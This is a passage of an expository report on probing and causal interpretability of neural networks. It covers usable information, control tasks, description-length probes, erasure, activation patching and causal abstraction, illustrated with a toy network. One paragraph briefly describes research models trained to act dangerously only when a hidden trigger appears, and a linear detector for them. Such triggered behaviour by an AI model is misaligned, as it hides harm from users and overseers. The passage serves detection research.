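They did mention one possible definition in a footnote. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had changed Shannon's definition in one place, by limiting the predictions that a reader can make. Let V be the set of predictors available to the reader. Each predictor f takes a value of X, or no input at all, and returns a probability for every possible value of Y. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss within the set,

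H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log₂ f[X](Y)], over all f in V,

where E is the average over X and Y, and "inf" means the lowest value that the loss can reach or approach. H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the predictors get no input. The usable information from X to Y is the drop in loss that X makes possible:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

Xu and colleagues require that the reader can always ignore X, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with a fixed Gaussian spread, usable information is proportional to the R² of linear regression, which is the share of variance explained.

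Unlike mutual information, usable information can be greater in one direction than the other. Cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. A reader with limited time can therefore learn much more about such a function's output from its input than about its input from its output. Usable information is also easier to estimate from samples than mutual information, which is hard to estimate when there are hundreds of activations. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating usable information shrinks as the sample grows, provided the set of predictors is not too complex. Finzi and colleagues' epiplexity applies a related limit to what an observer can learn from data.

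Processing can increase usable information because the data processing inequality assumes a reader without limits. Such a reader can compute t(X) from X, so it can predict from X whatever it can predict from t(X). A linear reader cannot compute a non-linear t. If an earlier part of the system computes t, the linear reader can make predictions from t(X) that it could not make from X.

### The toy network with a logistic reader

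In the toy network, V can be the set of logistic predictors, the simplest kind of probe, that read h and g. The hidden state carries one full bit of Shannon information about each of the three properties below. All three depend only on h, and giving weight to g doesn't improve the predictions.

| Property | Value at h = 0, 1, 2, 3 | Shannon information | Usable information | Usable after the added layer |
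|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| b | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 bit | 0.15 bits | 1 bit |
| a differs from b | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

To predict a, the reader needs an S-shaped curve that crosses one half at h = 1.5. With a slope (the number that multiplies h) of 10, the average loss is 0.005 bits. Steeper curves bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is the full bit.

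For b, no such curve fits well. By symmetry, the best one also crosses one half at h = 1.5, and its slope is about 0.91. On this curve, the probability that b = 1 is 0.204, 0.388, 0.612 and 0.796 for the four values of h. Since b is actually 0, 1, 0 and 1, the correct values get probabilities of 0.796, 0.388, 0.388 and 0.796. The losses are 0.329, 1.364, 1.364 and 0.329 bits, which average 0.847, so the usable information is 1 − 0.847 = 0.153 bits. Slopes of 0.8 and 1.0 give slightly less, 0.151 and 0.152 bits.

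The values of "a differs from b" are the same in reverse order, so a rising curve and its falling mirror image have the same average loss. This loss is a convex function of the curve's two constants, so averaging the constants of the two curves gives a curve that does at least as well. That curve is flat, so the best reader always answers one half and extracts no information about whether a differs from b. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes this situation, in which a highly non-linear encoding has high total information but low usable information.

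Accuracy would have hidden the difference between the last two properties, because the best yes-or-no threshold gets each of them right on six of the eight inputs. The logistic reader of b is right on only half the inputs, because it gives the wrong value the higher probability at h = 1 and h = 2. Its 0.153 bits come from the fairly high probability it gives the correct value at h = 0 and h = 3. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a single-case version of the measure, which is negative when the reader would have done better to ignore the input. For the logistic reader of b, it is +0.67 bits at h = 0 and h = 3 and −0.36 bits at h = 1 and h = 2.

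The added layer, with units u, v and w, made b readable to a linear threshold. It also makes "a differs from b" readable, because that value equals u − w. The usable information about each rises to a full bit.

### Control tasks

The result depends on the choice of V. Researchers had already worried about a more practical version of this choice. When a large probe tags words correctly, the activations may encode parts of speech, or the probe may have learned grammar from its many labelled examples.

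*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compares a probe's accuracy on a real task with its accuracy on a control task. The real task was to predict 45 part-of-speech tags from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, each word in the vocabulary got a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word, and its accuracy measures how much it can memorise. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

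A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its slightly better score on real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units reduced accuracy on random tags to 80.6% and hardly changed accuracy on real ones. Selectivity could also rank layers differently from accuracy. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the probe could identify individual words more easily in the first layer.

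Pimentel and colleagues objected that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table. Selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations cannot help with random tags. They can, because a probe has to recognise a word before it can look up its tag, and some activations make words easier to recognise than others. The paper's probe, which prompts the language model itself, got 74.5% of the random tags right, about 20 points below its score on the real tags. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, though another test in the paper suggested the opposite.

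### Counting the cost of the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured the effort of extraction directly, in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of sentences, but only Alice has the tags and wants to send them to Bob. If both had a good probe, Alice could send each tag in only log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that tag. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it. A complicated probe may predict well and still make the total larger.

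Voita and Titov calculated this total, the description length, in two ways. With the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights, using fewer bits for weights whose exact values matter less. With the online code, she sends only the tags, in blocks. She sends the first 0.1% with a code that treats all tags as equally likely, and both sides train the same probe on them. Alice uses the probe to send the next 0.1%, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and the blocks grow until the last one covers half the data. If a probe can learn the pattern from a few examples, the later blocks take few bits to send.

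The results below are for ELMo on about 950,000 tagged words. Transmitting the tags without a probe would take about 5.2 million bits. Layer 0 consists of ELMo's word vectors, which don't depend on context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Online code, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 kilobits |

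At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags was much longer. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison at this layer with probes of ten sizes. The random tags had higher accuracy at eight of those sizes but never had the shorter code. The variational code, which removes unnecessary units from the probe during training, also produced much smaller probes for the real tags.

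They also replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones. On another, larger set of sentences, the accuracy at layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. This partly solves the puzzle that Pimentel and colleagues raised. The random layers may carry as much Shannon information about the tags as the trained ones, but in a form that is harder to extract.

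### Probes in 2025 and 2026

Control tasks have become a fairly routine check. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses them for part-of-speech probes, as Hewitt and Liang proposed. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to report such baselines, to prefer simple probes, and to consider description length when higher accuracy requires a more complex probe. They also caution that a successful probe shows only that information is available, and that a failed probe does not show it is absent. A success may suggest a hypothesis about what the network does with the information, which other methods then have to test.

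Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) illustrate that last warning in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They collected hidden states from two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, as the models wrote out their reasoning. They copied each state into a run where the model had to answer at once, and recorded whether the answer was right. They then trained linear probes to predict this result from the state alone, and tested them on questions not used in training. Across 25 tasks, the probes ranked a state that led to a right answer above one that did not 84% of the time for Llama and 80% for Qwen, where chance is 50%.

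On one of Qwen's tasks, which involved judging causes, the figure was only 52%. Mehrafarin and Konstas also averaged the helpful and the unhelpful states separately for each question, and used the two averages to adjust the state from which the model answered directly. Accuracy on that task rose from 56% to 86%. The two kinds of state apparently did differ, but in a way that a single linear probe for the whole task could not detect.

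Sometimes it is enough that a simple reader can extract the information. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models trained to behave dangerously only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues took a model's average activations for prompts such as "Are you doing something dangerous? yes" and subtracted the average for the same prompts with "no". The resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly, although none of the examples used to find it contained the trigger. A warning system can use such a detector even if nobody understands how the model produces the behaviour.

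### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes would miss a great deal if networks usually stored information the way h stores b. The linear representation hypothesis says that they usually don't. It holds that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction φ in the space of activations, so that multiplying the activations x by φ, number by number, and adding up the products gives roughly the strength of the concept. In its strong version, the activations are approximately a sum of such directions,

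x ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …,

where each α is the strength of one concept in the current input. A weaker version says this only of some concepts. Either way, the hypothesis is about format. A reversible scrambling of the activations would preserve all their Shannon information but could make every concept unreadable to a linear probe.

Barez and colleagues find good support for the weaker version. Linear probes succeed for many properties in many models, and adding a direction to the activations can change a model's behaviour in the expected way. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) offer a simple test. They added an image model's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball. The sum resembled the activations for a picture of both, and the same pattern held in ten further examples. Adding the pictures' pixels did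 not work in the same way.

In theory, a network trained to classify data recovers the factors that generated the data, up to a linear transformation, if the data determine those factors and the task depends on all of them. The second condition is hard to meet because most tasks depend on only some of the facts about an image or a text.

Word order is a problem for the strong version. If the activations for "cats chase dogs" were just the sum of a direction for each word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same activations. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that networks combine each word with its role before adding. In the simplest case, "cats" is 1, "dogs" is 2, and each sentence is a list with the subject first and the object second. Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become [1, 2] and [2, 1], whereas a plain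 sum would give 3 for both. In general, each word and each role has its own list of numbers, and the network multiplies each word's list by its role's list and adds up the products.

McCoy and colleagues tested this on seven large language models by replacing the activations with ones calculated from such a formula, and the models behaved much as before. In one edit, they changed the role of "clever" in the activations for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

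The result is stronger evidence against a plain sum of word directions than against linear reading, because a linear procedure can still recover which word fills which role. The sum could also still work if "cats as subject" and "cats as object" had separate directions. McCoy and colleagues think this unlikely, since a model would need a separate direction for every combination of word and role. Their formula also worked for combinations they had left out when fitting it, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence.

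Linear reading also has counterexamples. Barez and colleagues list features spread over several interacting groups of directions, and algorithms that work through non-linear transformations. They regard the linear representation hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Researchers therefore have to check whether it holds for a particular property in a particular network.

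### Does the choice of reader make the result subjective?

All these measurements depend on the reader. Suppose an army intercepts an encrypted message about its enemy's plans. The message has high mutual information with the plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But Xu and colleagues point out that its usable information is close to zero for any realistic interceptor. The same message has high usable information for a recipient with the key.

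This is not true of every cipher. A one-time pad combines the message with a random key of the same length, used only once, and the result has no mutual information with the message. In the toy network, "a differs from b" works like a one-time pad for a, with b as the key. No reader can learn anything about a from it alone.

Later stages of the visual system can get no more information from sight about which object is in view than the signals leaving the retina carry, by the data processing inequality. If we judged encoding with an unlimited decoder, the retina would therefore encode object identity at least as well as the inferotemporal cortex, a late visual area in primates. A linear decoder identifies objects better from activity in the cortex, which is part of why neuroscientists say the cortex represents objects. Baker and colleagues note that using a linear decoder assumes something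 about what counts as a usable format.

One can object that the claim "the retina contains object identity" then depends as much on the researcher's choice of decoder as on the retina. Using the most powerful decoder possible would not remove that choice. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a stronger kind of claim, that a network carries out a particular algorithm. To test such a claim, researchers translate the network's activations into the steps of the algorithm, change them, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted translation can match any network to any algorithm. In its experiments, even language models with random weights passed the test perfectly for an algorithm that chooses the right name in a sentence. As training went on, simpler translations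 were enough. The informative result was the complexity of the translation required, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade that off against accuracy.

Usable information depends on the reader, but it isn't subjective. Solubility similarly depends on the solvent, since salt dissolves in water but not in oil, yet it is an objective property. Once we fix the inputs, the property and the set of predictors, the usable information has one value, and anyone who repeats the calculation for b will get 0.153 bits. Mutual information is also relative to a reader, in this case one who can compute anything, though no such reader exists. The objection does succeed against claims like "Layer 12 encodes number", which doesn't specify the reader, just as "this substance dissolves" doesn't specify the solvent.

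The right choice of reader depends on the purpose. Someone checking whether stored activations could leak private data should assume an attacker with a powerful non-linear decoder. A linear probe suits a warning system that has to run on every answer with little compute. For a claim about the network itself, the relevant reader is the rest of the network. A linear probe is a reasonable stand-in for the network's next step, because a layer usually starts by computing weighted sums, but later layers can do much more. In the toy network, three extra units raised the usable information about b from 0.15 bits to a full bit. Probing the hidden state cannot show whether a real network has such units in later layers, or whether anything depends on what they compute.

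## What the network itself uses

A linear probe can read bit c of the toy network as easily as bit a, but the network doesn't use c, because unit g, which holds it, has zero weight to the output. Observing activations and outputs alone cannot show this. If c happened to equal a for every input in the sample, g would predict the output perfectly and still have no effect on it.

An intervention removes this ambiguity. A researcher runs the network, changes g from 0 to 1 partway through, leaves h alone and lets the computation continue. The output stays the same on every input. Changing h from 1 to 2 in the same way flips the output. Because the researcher, rather than the input, sets the new value, any difference in the output must come from the change and not from something that usually accompanies it.

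Real networks probably often carry information they don't use. Their activations contain nearly all the information in the input, and ordinary training rewards correct outputs without penalising unused information.

### Tense that could not help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built a task in which verb tense was useless. Their networks had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard collection of about 393,000 training pairs, the researchers kept only the roughly 70,000 in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so tense could not help tell the three answers apart. They trained one version of each network on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of mixed tense. They then probed both versions for tense on separate sentences, where a guess is right half the time.

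The probe detected tense equally well after both kinds of training. For one recurrent network, its accuracy was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training. Similar experiments with the grammatical number of the subject gave 78.8% and 79.5%. Much of the information came from word embeddings produced by an earlier training task. When the embeddings started from random numbers instead, the probe's accuracy on tense for the same kind of network was only 61.4%, still above chance.

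These results show that a network can contain useless information that is easy to read. They don't quite rule out that the network uses this information, because Ravichander and colleagues never changed the activations. A network trained only on the past tense might still respond to the present tense by accident.

### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did change them. Their method removes a property from BERT's activations and measures the damage to BERT's own task, predicting words. It starts with an ordinary linear probe for the property, say part of speech. If the probe reads the property along a direction w (scaled to length 1), the next step deletes that direction from the activations x:

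x′ = x − (w·x)w.

The activations now have no component along w, but another direction may still encode the property. The researchers therefore train a new probe on x′, remove the direction it finds, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then pass the resulting activations to BERT's word-prediction layer.

Deleting directions harms performance regardless of what information they carry, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted an equal number of random directions for comparison. The results below are for BERT's last layer, with the word to be predicted visible in the input. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

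| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after erasure | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
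| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes found phrase boundaries easily, but erasing that information did not reduce the network's accuracy. Erasing coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for erasing random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasure lowered the network's accuracy. The result for grammatical relations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method deleted 738 of 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random lowered accuracy nearly as much.

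The phrase-boundary result also depends on whether the words are masked in the input. BERT trains mainly on predicting masked words. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the test on masked words, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random deletion lowered it only to 57.3%. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when predicting masked words. It may also use them in earlier layers but no longer need them by the last.

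The toy network shows how erasure can mislead. A linear probe can partly read b from h. Deleting the direction of h to erase b also deletes a, so the output fails as if the network had been using b. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues supply the erased property again, retrain the final step and check whether performance recovers. Performance would not recover in the toy network, because supplying b does not restore a. In BERT, it recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but reached only 74% for grammatical relations. Erasure also misses anything its probes cannot read. A linear probe on h cannot detect whether a differs from b, so there would be nothing to erase, even if a later layer used that property.

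More recent work erases smaller parts of a network's activations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines a linear probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B when the model is told to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. The paper breaks the activations into features and ranks them twice, by how closely they line up with the probe and by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 22 features appear in both top-200 lists.

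Deleting 16 features from both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. Part of the shared features' advantage is built in, because the second ranking selects for influence on the output. The 6% for the probe-only features is more informative, because it shows that a probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model uses. The gap between shared and probe-only features shrank to 12% against 8.5% when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False", regardless of which was correct, so the deletions did not make the model honest.

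Adding to a network's activations along a probe's direction can also fail to clearly change its behavior. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested this in Pythia language models of six sizes at eight points in training. A probe could read the target property almost perfectly from the first of these points onward, but in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training point, pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no clear effect compared with random pushes. The push was deliberately simple, at one place and along one direction, so other interventions might have worked.

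### Replacing one activation with another

In activation patching, a researcher replaces activations with those from a different input instead of deleting information. The researcher first runs the network on a source input and saves its activations. They then run it on a target input up to a chosen layer, overwrite some of the activations there with the saved ones, and let the run finish. If the output moves towards the one for the source, the replaced activations help determine the output.

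In the toy network, the source input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 gives h = 2 and g = 1. The target input a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 gives h = 1, g = 0 and an output of 0. Copying h from source to target changes the output to 1, while copying g leaves it at 0.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares patching with probing in a network that counts black shapes in an image. The network, a vision transformer with 12 layers, divides the image into patches and computes a list of activations for each. Another list, the CLS token, collects information from the patches, and the network computes its answer from this list. After training on images of one to ten shapes, the network counted without error on test images too.

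One experiment copied the activations at shape A from an image with shapes A and B into the same image without B. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though A is in both images. The activations at A evidently carried something about the rest of the image, although linear probes recovered the count poorly from such patches at that depth. In the final layers, the probes were over 90% accurate, but copying the patches had no effect.

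The CLS token showed a similar mismatch. Probes could read the count from it with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only near the end. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that later layers were still writing the count from the patches into the CLS token, which would override whatever the researchers had put there. By the last layers that transfer was over, and the patches held a count that the network no longer used, much like bit c.

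The pattern held across 20 pairs of images, but only one network and one artificial task were tested. With more shapes, patching often moved the answer only part of the way. Copying a rectangle from an image of three shapes into an image of the rectangle alone raised the count to 2, never to 3. So the middle-layer patches influence the count without holding a clean copy of it. Weak decoding followed by a strong effect doesn't contradict information theory, because the patches must differ between the two images for the copying to matter, and a simple probe decodes that difference poorly.

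Whether a network uses information can also depend on the task. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues gave four open-weight models long sequences of words that traced walks over a hidden grid, with an arbitrary word for each square. The models' activations for the words came to mirror the grid, and the models could continue a walk with a valid next word. But when they had to infer a rule such as "move two squares down" from a few examples and apply it, accuracy reached only about 40% even on a small grid. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the failure is not fully explained by an inability to learn the rule. Lepori and colleagues call the learned layout largely "inert" for such tasks. They base this on task performance and comparisons of activations, and did not swap any activations.

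### The Othello board

In the best-known positive case, a network does use the information a probe finds. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs and turn over each other's. The training data contained only lists of moves, with no board or rules, yet non-linear probes could recover from the model's activations which squares were empty, black or white. Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed, and the model's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This is much stronger evidence than the probe's output alone, because the predictions would have stayed the same if the model did not use the information.

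Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, cite the model as a possible case of a non-linear representation, but note that Nanda and colleagues disputed this later in 2023. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe works well if it is trained to predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black. Pushing the activations along the directions they found also changed the predicted moves as expected. Determining a disc's colour requires knowing both whether its owner is about to move and which colour is about to move. A linear probe cannot combine these two facts, just as it cannot work out whether a differs from b in the toy network. The first probes needed a hidden layer because they were trained to predict the wrong variable, colour.

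### When a network implements an algorithm

The Othello experiments test whether one kind of information affects the output. A stronger claim is that the network computes its answer by particular steps. Under the definition used in causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if swapping an internal state of the network has an effect that corresponds to swapping the matching state of the algorithm.

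Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with an algorithm that takes two pairs of items and outputs yes if both pairs match or both differ, and no otherwise. It first computes B₁, which is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if not, then computes B₂ in the same way for the second pair, and checks whether B₁ equals B₂. If the main input is (1, 1) and (0, 1), then B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and the output is no. Now replace B₁ with its value from another input whose first pair is (1, 0). B₁ becomes 0, which equals B₂, so the output changes to yes.

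In a small network they built by hand, two hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). The two are equal exactly when the first pair matches, so together they play the part of B₁. Copying both units from the second input into the run on the first should therefore change the network's answer to yes as well, and it does. In general, if V is a variable in algorithm A and h_V is the matching part of network N, the requirement is

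N(x; h_V ← h_V(x′)) = A(x; V ← V(x′))

for every main input x and every source x′. The arrow means "overwrite with the value from the source". Researchers usually report the percentage of swaps for which the two sides agree.

Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own set of units. When researchers trained a network on this task, they found no group of units that matched B₁, but they found a match after rotating the space of activations. Such a rotation is one kind of alignment map, a reversible function φ that re-expresses the activations as a new list of numbers. Researchers make the swap in the new list and then convert back with φ⁻¹. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a match under some map does not by itself show where each variable is in the original network.

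### Matching almost anything

The definition leaves open which maps φ to allow. Sutter and colleagues show that an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm under five assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. No two inputs may give the same activations at any layer. Every output must be reachable from some state of every layer. The network must be large enough, and ordered in such a way, that the algorithm's steps fit into its layers. It must also solve the task, so that it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

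The toy network gives an idea of how this can happen. One roundabout algorithm for reporting a computes V, which is 1 if a differs from b, and keeps a copy of b. It then outputs 1 if V differs from b, so the output always equals a.

| h | V | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The map can relabel each value of h as the pair (V, b) in its row. For example, h = 1 becomes (1, 1). Replacing its V with V = 0 from another input gives (0, 1), which converts back to h = 3, so the network outputs 1. The algorithm also outputs 1, because 0 differs from 1. The two outputs match for every other swap too. The toy network only computes 2a + b and applies a cut-off, but it passes this test for comparing a with b and then undoing the comparison, because the comparison takes place in the map.

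*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes an explanation that reproduces a network's outputs from one that also matches its intermediate steps. The roundabout algorithm shows that swaps alone cannot establish a match in the intermediate steps if the map is free to supply those steps.

The experiments of Sutter and colleagues went beyond the theorem, because the random-weight language models that passed their test could not do the task. Each prompt in the task introduces two people, says that one of them gives something to someone, and asks for the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. Pythia models with 31 and 70 million weights never learn this task, yet a non-linear map could match them to the algorithm both before and after training, though less closely after. The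 410-million-weight model starts to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage. On the task with two pairs, the most complex maps achieved over 80% agreement with an untrained network. The maps were trained to send swapped states wherever the algorithm's answer requires, and this training could find such maps even when the networks had not learned the task.

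### Which maps to allow

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps. This rules out the roundabout algorithm, because under a linear map, raising h in the source can only push the new h steadily in one direction, whereas V goes 0, 1, 1, 0. Like linear probes, the restriction also suits the weighted sums that layers usually begin with. In the 410-million-weight model, agreement under linear maps roughly followed the model's ability to do the task. But the restriction assumes that networks format information linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store symbols in a plainly non-linear way, which a linear search would miss. As of 2025, however, they knew of no such causal variable in a large pretrained language model.

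Linear maps can also be too permissive. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) shows that they can join a direction that doesn't affect the output to one that does. In the toy network again, we can rewrite h and g as the pair (g, h − 2g), which is a reversible linear map. For the input a = b = c = 0, both numbers are 0. If we swap in g = 1 from an input with c = 1 and keep the second number at 0, h has to rise to 2, and the output flips. The flip happens because the map moved h along with g, but it looks as if c controls the output.

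The same effect appears in real models. With a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to determine whether Pythia-1B preferred a singular or a plural verb, although gender doesn't affect verb number in English. A second case is more worrying because researchers had proposed it as a real mechanism. Llama-3.1-8B might compute a variable for carrying the one when it adds two-digit numbers, and a trained map seemed to find this variable. But deleting the two dimensions the map used lowered accuracy on sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so addition hardly depended on them.

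Their linear map works partly by amplifying small differences. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, already prevents this by using linear maps that cannot make a difference larger. That restriction would block some false matches but not all, because Sutter and colleagues prove, under stricter conditions, a version of their result for pure rotations, which don't amplify differences either.

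Geiger and colleagues instead accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, because the map lets a researcher predict and control the effect of each swap. But they argue that some of these matches explain nothing. We usually want an explanation to help us predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. If a child solves the task with two pairs by comparing relations, the same method should work for arrows as well as faces. A map built from states that play no natural part in the network gives us no reason to expect the network to generalize this way.

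This justifies testing maps on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear maps on one set of names and tested them on another, agreement was low. But the new inputs have to differ from the training inputs in the right way. The maps had done well on unseen sentences with familiar names, and the false gender feature also passed on sentences held back from training. A failed test is ambiguous too, because the network itself may use the algorithm only for a narrow range of inputs.

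A preference for simple maps is harder to justify in general. As with simple probes, the less a map can compute, the less of the algorithm it can supply. Geiger and colleagues add that learning systems seem to favour compact solutions, so simple explanations may predict better. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the argument does not settle how to weigh simplicity against accuracy. Requiring generalisation is the best supported of the three restrictions because it does not depend on any prior view about format, but it works only alongside some limit on the maps.

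### What an intervention can miss

Any intervention may put the network in a state that it never reaches by itself. Under the map (g, h − 2g), the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 has h = 2, and swapping in g = 1 raises h to 4, a value that no input produces. The toy network still gives an output, but a larger one might contain units that respond only beyond h = 3. The intervention would then show what those units can do, but not what happens on real inputs. Sutter and colleagues discuss earlier work on "dormant" directions, which are inactive on ordinary data and affect the output only when someone sets them artificially. Critics have replied that passing through normally unused directions does not by itself invalidate an experiment.

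Researchers can check how much an intervention disturbs the network. Tiwari and colleagues report that deleting their shared features removed only 5.7% of the size of the activations on average, and that Gemma still answered "True" or "False" every time. Such checks catch gross damage, but they would not have caught the first swap under the linear map. That swap produced h = 2 and g = 1, a state the network can reach in normal operation, but not from an input with a = 0.

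An intervention can also have no effect even when the network uses the information, if a second route also carries it. Suppose we give the toy network another hidden unit k that copies a, and let the output be 1 if h is at least 2 or k is 1. Setting h to 0 changes nothing because k still carries a, and setting k to 0 changes nothing because h still carries it. If we only set units to 0, we have to do it to both to see that the output depends on a. Patching one unit can also reveal this dependence, but only in one direction. Copying h = 2 into a run with a = 0 flips the output, while copying h = 0 into a run with a = 1 does not.

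Language models appear to have such reserves. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that when researchers remove a component, the rest of the model can compensate. They therefore treat the small loss in performance on addition as strong evidence, but not proof, that the model does not use the two deleted dimensions.

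## When an internal state represents something and can be wrong

Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher might explain the mistake by saying the model took "waltzes" for a verb. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses this invented case to show what such explanations assume. Some activations must carry information about parts of speech, affect the answer, and be wrong about this word. In the report's toy network, unit h carries information about a, and the output depends on h, but neither fact determines what would count as an error.

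### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the state that does the representing, from its content, what that state represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes the content of a network's state as an external condition that matters to the task, such as an object, a property or a relation.

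Research on neural networks often uses the word "feature" both for the part of a network that represents something (the vehicle) and for what it represents (the content). The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* finds both meanings within single papers. Olah and colleagues (2020), for example, write that weights connect features, which must then be parts of the network, but also that neurons recognise "dog related features", which are parts of dogs. Even a complete account of the vehicle, including whether it is one unit or a direction across many units, can leave open whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things.

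Harding takes the vehicle to be the whole pattern of activations across a task's inputs, not the activations for one input. A single message is informative only relative to the other messages that could have been sent. Someone who sees that h equals 2 can't infer anything about a without knowing which values h takes when a is 0. One vehicle can also carry several contents, as h carries both a and b.

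### A dog, or a dog or a fox at dusk?

Correlational information cannot be false. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) defines information as whatever one can learn from the causal history of an object or event, so a rock conveys information just as a thermometer does. But unlike a rock, a thermometer has a function, which is to show temperature, so it can be wrong. If it sticks at 20 degrees on a freezing day, its reading is wrong.

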